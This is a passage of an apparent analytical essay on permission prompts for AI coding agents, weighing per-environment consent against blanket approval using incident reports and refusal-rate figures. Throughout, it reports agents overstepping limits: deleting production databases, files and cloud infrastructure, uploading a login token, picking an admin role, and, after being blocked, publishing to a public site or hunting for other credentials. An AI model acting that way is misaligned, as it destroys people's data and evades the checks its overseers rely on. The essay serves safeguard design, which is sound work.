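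The credentials would differ, though. Lhotka's desktops can reach his Kubernetes cluster, while some of his tools are missing from the laptop or not set up there. The login might be harmless in itself and still let the next command reach the cluster.

Whether an action can be undone depends only loosely on where it runs. In a September 2026 case from TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which happened entirely on one computer, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of files and leave the originals alone. One test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the git history needed to restore them.

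A mistake can be worse on a laptop without backups than on a well-run server. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, recovered a customer's production data after an agent deleted it in April 2026, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The second premise is strongest when a command could affect other people. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A command that affects only a laptop can't cause that sort of damage.

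On a shared system, a developer who clicks "Yes" at a prompt can accept a risk to their own files but can't consent for colleagues whose jobs run there. The organisation has to protect those colleagues through its access rules.

### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior and has named three cases from it that involved systems beyond the user's own files. Anthropic hasn't said what the users had approved in the harness, so it is partly guesswork whether a permission prompt would have changed what happened.

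An agent once deleted branches from a remote git repository after misreading an instruction. In Anthropic's adapted version of such an incident, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude lists the remote branches, selects some by a pattern and issues a delete command, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

Developers contact their remote repositories constantly, so a prompt shown only on first contact would probably have appeared earlier, for a harmless download, and the developer would have approved it. A prompt shown before the deletion, listing the branches by name, would have been more likely to prevent it.

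In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal compute cluster. A prompt when the agent first contacted the cluster could have exposed the mistake if the task had nothing to do with the cluster, but it probably wouldn't have helped if the engineer was already using it. The harm came from what the agent sent, so the prompt would also have needed to mention the token.

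The third case, an attempt to run migrations against a production database, is closest to the laptop example. If the developer had meant to change a test copy, they could well have refused a prompt that identified the database as production. But a migration command often takes the database's address from a configuration file, so its text can be identical for test and production. The harness would have to work out the destination before displaying it.

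Anthropic's August article describes two more actions that auto mode stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A first-contact prompt would have given the developer a chance to refuse before the report was published, unless they used that site regularly. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Both roles belonged to the same account, so a check for new environments might not have flagged the choice.

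### Databases deleted in 2025 and 2026

The best-known case of 2025 happened in an environment where the agent was already working. In July, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent on Replit, an online development platform, had deleted his production database even though he had told it to make no more changes. A consent prompt shown when the agent first entered that environment would have come too early to help. Replit responded in part by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which creates a boundary where a permission check could apply.

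A case from April 2026 is harder to classify. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a Railway customer that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Crane, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. To fix it, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the production database, using `curl` and a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24.

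Crane doesn't say which approval setting was on. The `curl` command contacted Railway's general API, through which the token gave access to both staging and production. If the agent had already used that API for its staging work, a rule requiring approval for each new host would not have triggered a prompt, but a rule requiring approval for each new credential would have, because the token came from a file outside the task.

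The developer might still have approved it. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the agent had given the same guess when stating its purpose, the developer would have seen what looked like a staging deletion during staging work.

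In two other cases, the developer had deliberately given the agent access to production. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev tried to move a website onto the same Amazon cloud infrastructure as an existing one, DataTalks.Club. He used Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description, but forgot the file that recorded what already existed, so Claude Code created duplicates.

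When Grigorev supplied the file, he expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates. Instead, the agent followed the file and ran a "destroy" operation, which wiped both sites and a database with 2.5 years of records. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. A first-contact prompt would have appeared at the start, when he wanted the agent to use the account, before the file created the danger. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive steps himself.

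The other case comes from a Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) relayed in Russian in July in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database hosted on Supabase and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a comparison. But the agent gave the live database as the "shadow database", a scratch copy that the tool empties before use.

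The command reset all 22 tables. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover much of the data from backups and other sources. The developer would almost certainly have approved a prompt shown at first contact with the new environment, and even a prompt for this exact command might have looked harmless.

| Incident | What the developer had approved or asked for | Was the environment new? | Would a first-contact prompt have helped? |
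| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote branch deletion | A clean-up; tool approvals unknown | Probably not | Probably not |
| Token upload | Unknown | Unclear | Perhaps, if the task didn't need the cluster |
| Production migration | Unknown | Possibly | Probably, if the harness could identify the database |
| Replit | Work on the application, then no more changes | No | No |
| PocketOS | A staging task; approval setting unknown | The credential was, the host probably wasn't | Perhaps, if it covered new credentials |
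| DataTalks.Club | Terraform work on the cloud account | No | No |
| Supabase | Direct work on the live database | No | No |
| Windows junctions | Work on copies | No | No |

A first-contact prompt had a reasonable chance of helping in at most three of these eight cases. The list can't show how often such prompts would help in general, because lost databases are much more likely to be reported than refused logins. It does suggest that many serious mistakes happen in places where the developer has already let the agent in.

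### Counting the prompts

Suppose that in one session an agent runs 120 commands on a developer's laptop, then ten on each of three remote hosts. The developer would see 150 prompts if every command needed approval, four if each environment needed it once, and one if a single approval covered the whole session.

People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, 150 prompts would take about 20 minutes and four would take about half a minute. Yan's participants weren't developers and had no other work to return to, so an interruption probably takes more of a developer's time. Even so, three extra prompts seem a small burden in a session of this size. The burden is much greater for someone whose agent creates a new test machine every few minutes, unless the harness groups those machines.

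The testers in the study by Anthropic refused about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose those rates applied to 100 sessions like the one above, each with one clearly dangerous command on a remote host:

| What the developer approves | Prompts per session | Dangerous commands refused in 100 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All commands, once | 1 | 0 |
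| Every action | 150 | About 5 |
| Each environment once, if the dangerous command is the first on its host | 4 | About 17 |
| Each environment once, if it is equally likely to be any of the ten | 4 | About 2 |
| The laptop once, then every remote command | 31 | Probably between 5 and 17 |

These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because the rates come from ordinary prompts and not from warnings about a new host.

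The figure in the fourth row is low because approval for a host also covers the nine commands that follow. The developer would see the dangerous command only a tenth of the time, and would refuse it in about 17% of those cases. On these assumptions, asking once per environment catches more dangerous commands than asking every time only if at least roughly 30% of them are the first command on their host.

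The calculation leaves out one advantage of the environment prompt, which is that a developer who sees an unfamiliar host may refuse it. That would stop all ten commands, including a dangerous one that hasn't appeared yet. The refusal rate could be much higher than 17%, but it hasn't been measured. At the available rates, even a prompt that displays the dangerous command early would fail to stop about 83 out of 100.

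Auto mode blocked 89% of the same planted commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This suggests that a human check won't catch most of what an automated reviewer misses, although a prompt that reveals a new destination might help more.

### More prompts and less attention

Opponents of a new prompt can point to approval fatigue, since it may become one more thing that developers approve by habit.

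The effect on the number of prompts depends on how the developer approves commands now. In the example, a developer with a blanket approval would see three more prompts, while one who approves every action would see 146 fewer, because they could approve the laptop's commands broadly without also approving commands in production. That reduction could make developers less likely to turn off prompts altogether.

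People would not necessarily read the remaining prompts carefully, and Yan's experiment provided no evidence that they would. The better-supported benefits are the time saved and a clearer limit on a broad approval.

### When the task already names the server

A developer who types "find out why `web1` is slow" has already chosen the server and given a reason for using it. A prompt asking whether the agent may use `web1` would reasonably annoy them, add little information, and train them to click through the next prompt.

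The objection is right, but it supports keeping a better record of consent more than it supports blanket approval. The harness can treat the typed request as approval to use `web1` to find out why the server is slow. That normally includes reading its logs, but it doesn't include restarting its database.

Interpreting the sentence is the hard part. An automated reviewer may read too much into it, as Anthropic found with its own reviewer. Having the developer confirm a list of hosts at the start would avoid this. The example would then need two prompts, one for the laptop and one for the list.

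Naming an environment in a permission grant is useful only if the system can distinguish that environment from others. The PocketOS agent was told to work in staging, but that instruction didn't restrict the token it had found, which could delete a production volume.

### When a host name is a poor guide

Asking for consent whenever an agent connects to a new host name can interrupt low-risk work and miss high-risk actions. Lhotka's office desktop would count as new, and so would an empty test machine that the agent is about to delete. But the PocketOS command reached production through a cloud interface, without an SSH login. The DataTalks.Club and Supabase agents also caused damage through tools that manage cloud systems and databases.

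This objection seriously weakens any rule that checks only for `ssh`. One reply is that an environment also includes cloud accounts and the identity used to reach them. A rule that checked these would have triggered a prompt in the PocketOS case because the token was new, even though the address was probably familiar.

The harness may still be unable to identify the destination. A `curl` command contains an address and perhaps a token, but these may not show which database it will affect. Requiring approval whenever the destination is unclear would bring back many of the prompts the rule was meant to prevent.

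Services can help by issuing credentials that work in only one environment. Abdelwahab says Railway lets users limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it. If the PocketOS agent had used a token limited to staging, its request to delete a production volume should have failed. The failure would also have been a clear reason for the harness to stop and tell the developer that the agent had tried to leave staging.

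A poor environment identifier is a reason to build a better one and to avoid consent prompts on harmless machines. It doesn't suggest that a developer who approved local tests also agreed to a production login.

### When nobody is there to answer

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on the website for Anthropic's Claude, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If the harness had stopped at 10:20 to wait for approval of a new host, most of the night's working time would have been lost.

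Before an overnight run, the developer needs to decide which environments the agent may use. They can approve the machines the experiments require and have the harness refuse all others. If the harness refuses a host, the agent can continue with work that doesn't need it and report the refusal in the morning.

A run may still fail if the agent needs a host that the developer forgot to list. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs non-interactively, repeated blocks end the process because there is nobody to ask. A failed overnight run is still easier to accept than a deleted database, but a company with hundreds of such runs will want to list hosts carefully.

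A refusal can also lead an agent to look for another way to do the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that got an authentication error began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. The PocketOS agent apparently did something similar. So refusing one command is not enough if the agent can find other credentials on the same machine.

The prompt can appear somewhere other than the laptop. Before auto mode was available, the same Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to Slack for a person to decide. This helps when the developer is away from the desk, but someone still has to be awake to respond.

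Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which they run unless the user has cancelled them. That might suit a command that reads the status of a test machine. For a first login to production, it would be strange to treat a developer's silence as consent, since they might be asleep.

### Whether other limits protect better

A login account that can only read logs protects a server even when the developer approves every request without looking, which a permission prompt can't do. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway also changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already the case for volumes deleted through its dashboard. The delay helps whether an agent or a person makes the mistake.

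Both remedies have limits. Delaying deletions doesn't help if the agent has already sent a secret elsewhere. Narrow credentials help only if someone chooses them correctly. Crane, the founder of a software company, writes that he created his token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. He says Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

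Some tasks also need powerful credentials. An agent that has to repair a production database must be able to change it, and a login that allows the repair can also allow an unwanted deletion. Preventing the deletion then depends on a person or program checking the agent's actions against its task.

An automated reviewer can do part of that work, though it performs much worse when the request is vague, as the test by Ji and colleagues showed. Asking the developer directly can supply information the conversation lacks, such as whether the task includes `prod-1`.

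Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for ordinary sessions but checks every tool call by hand when a session works on production infrastructure, according to Vorwerck. Gusto also sends the traffic from its agents' connected tools through a proxy that checks it and keeps permissions narrow. Because Vorwerck's article promotes auto mode, Kunsman's decision not to use it for production is more informative than his praise for it elsewhere.

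### Four positions compared

Suppose one of the three remote hosts in the example session is sensitive. If the agent asks about every action on that host and asks once for each of the other three environments, the user sees 13 prompts.

| Position | Prompts in the example | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry every approval over | 1 | A machine with no access to anything important | The developer may never see a command that reaches another environment |
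| Ask once per environment | 4 | A few stable hosts, some of them unrelated to the task | One answer covers everything the agent later does there |
| Ask per action on sensitive hosts | 13 | Production systems and shared clusters | Someone has to identify those hosts, and people still approve many bad requests |
| Leave it to a reviewer | Usually 0 | Long or unattended runs | It can misread vague consent and miss effects that the command doesn't reveal |

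Carrying every approval over is simple and follows the wording of the grant. This is reasonable in a disposable container without credentials, where the agent can't reach anything important. On an ordinary laptop, it relies on the developer remembering every key, token and configuration file the agent can reach, which can go badly wrong, as the PocketOS case shows.

Asking once per environment is the strongest option on grounds of consent. The prompt corrects a likely misunderstanding when it starts to matter and gives the developer a choice that the original menu left out. That could justify it even if it prevented few accidents. But if most developers click "Yes" without reading, they haven't made much of a decision, and the record of their approval is mainly useful for assigning blame afterwards.

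The incidents better support requiring approval for each action on sensitive systems, at least for changes and deletions. Grigorev had knowingly put the agent to work on the account it wiped, but a prompt for the "destroy" operation would have reached him at the right time, and he now insists on reviewing such steps himself. With only 13 prompts in the session, the developer would also face these decisions before the long run of approvals after which testers did worst. Reviewing each command might still have failed in the Supabase case, where the destructive command looked like a comparison.

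An automated reviewer should handle most routine commands, since it catches far more of the obvious dangers than a developer does and doesn't tire. It makes sense to ask the developer as well when neither the task nor the settings mention the environment, and again before a destructive change to production. Both the reviewer and the developer will sometimes be wrong, so narrow credentials and delayed deletion should be in place to limit the damage.

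By default, an agent should ask for fresh consent in a new environment, provided that developers can easily let approvals carry over to hosts they have named. A developer who wants approvals to carry over can turn that option on, but one who doesn't realise that "all commands" includes production has no reason to look for a setting that would exclude it.
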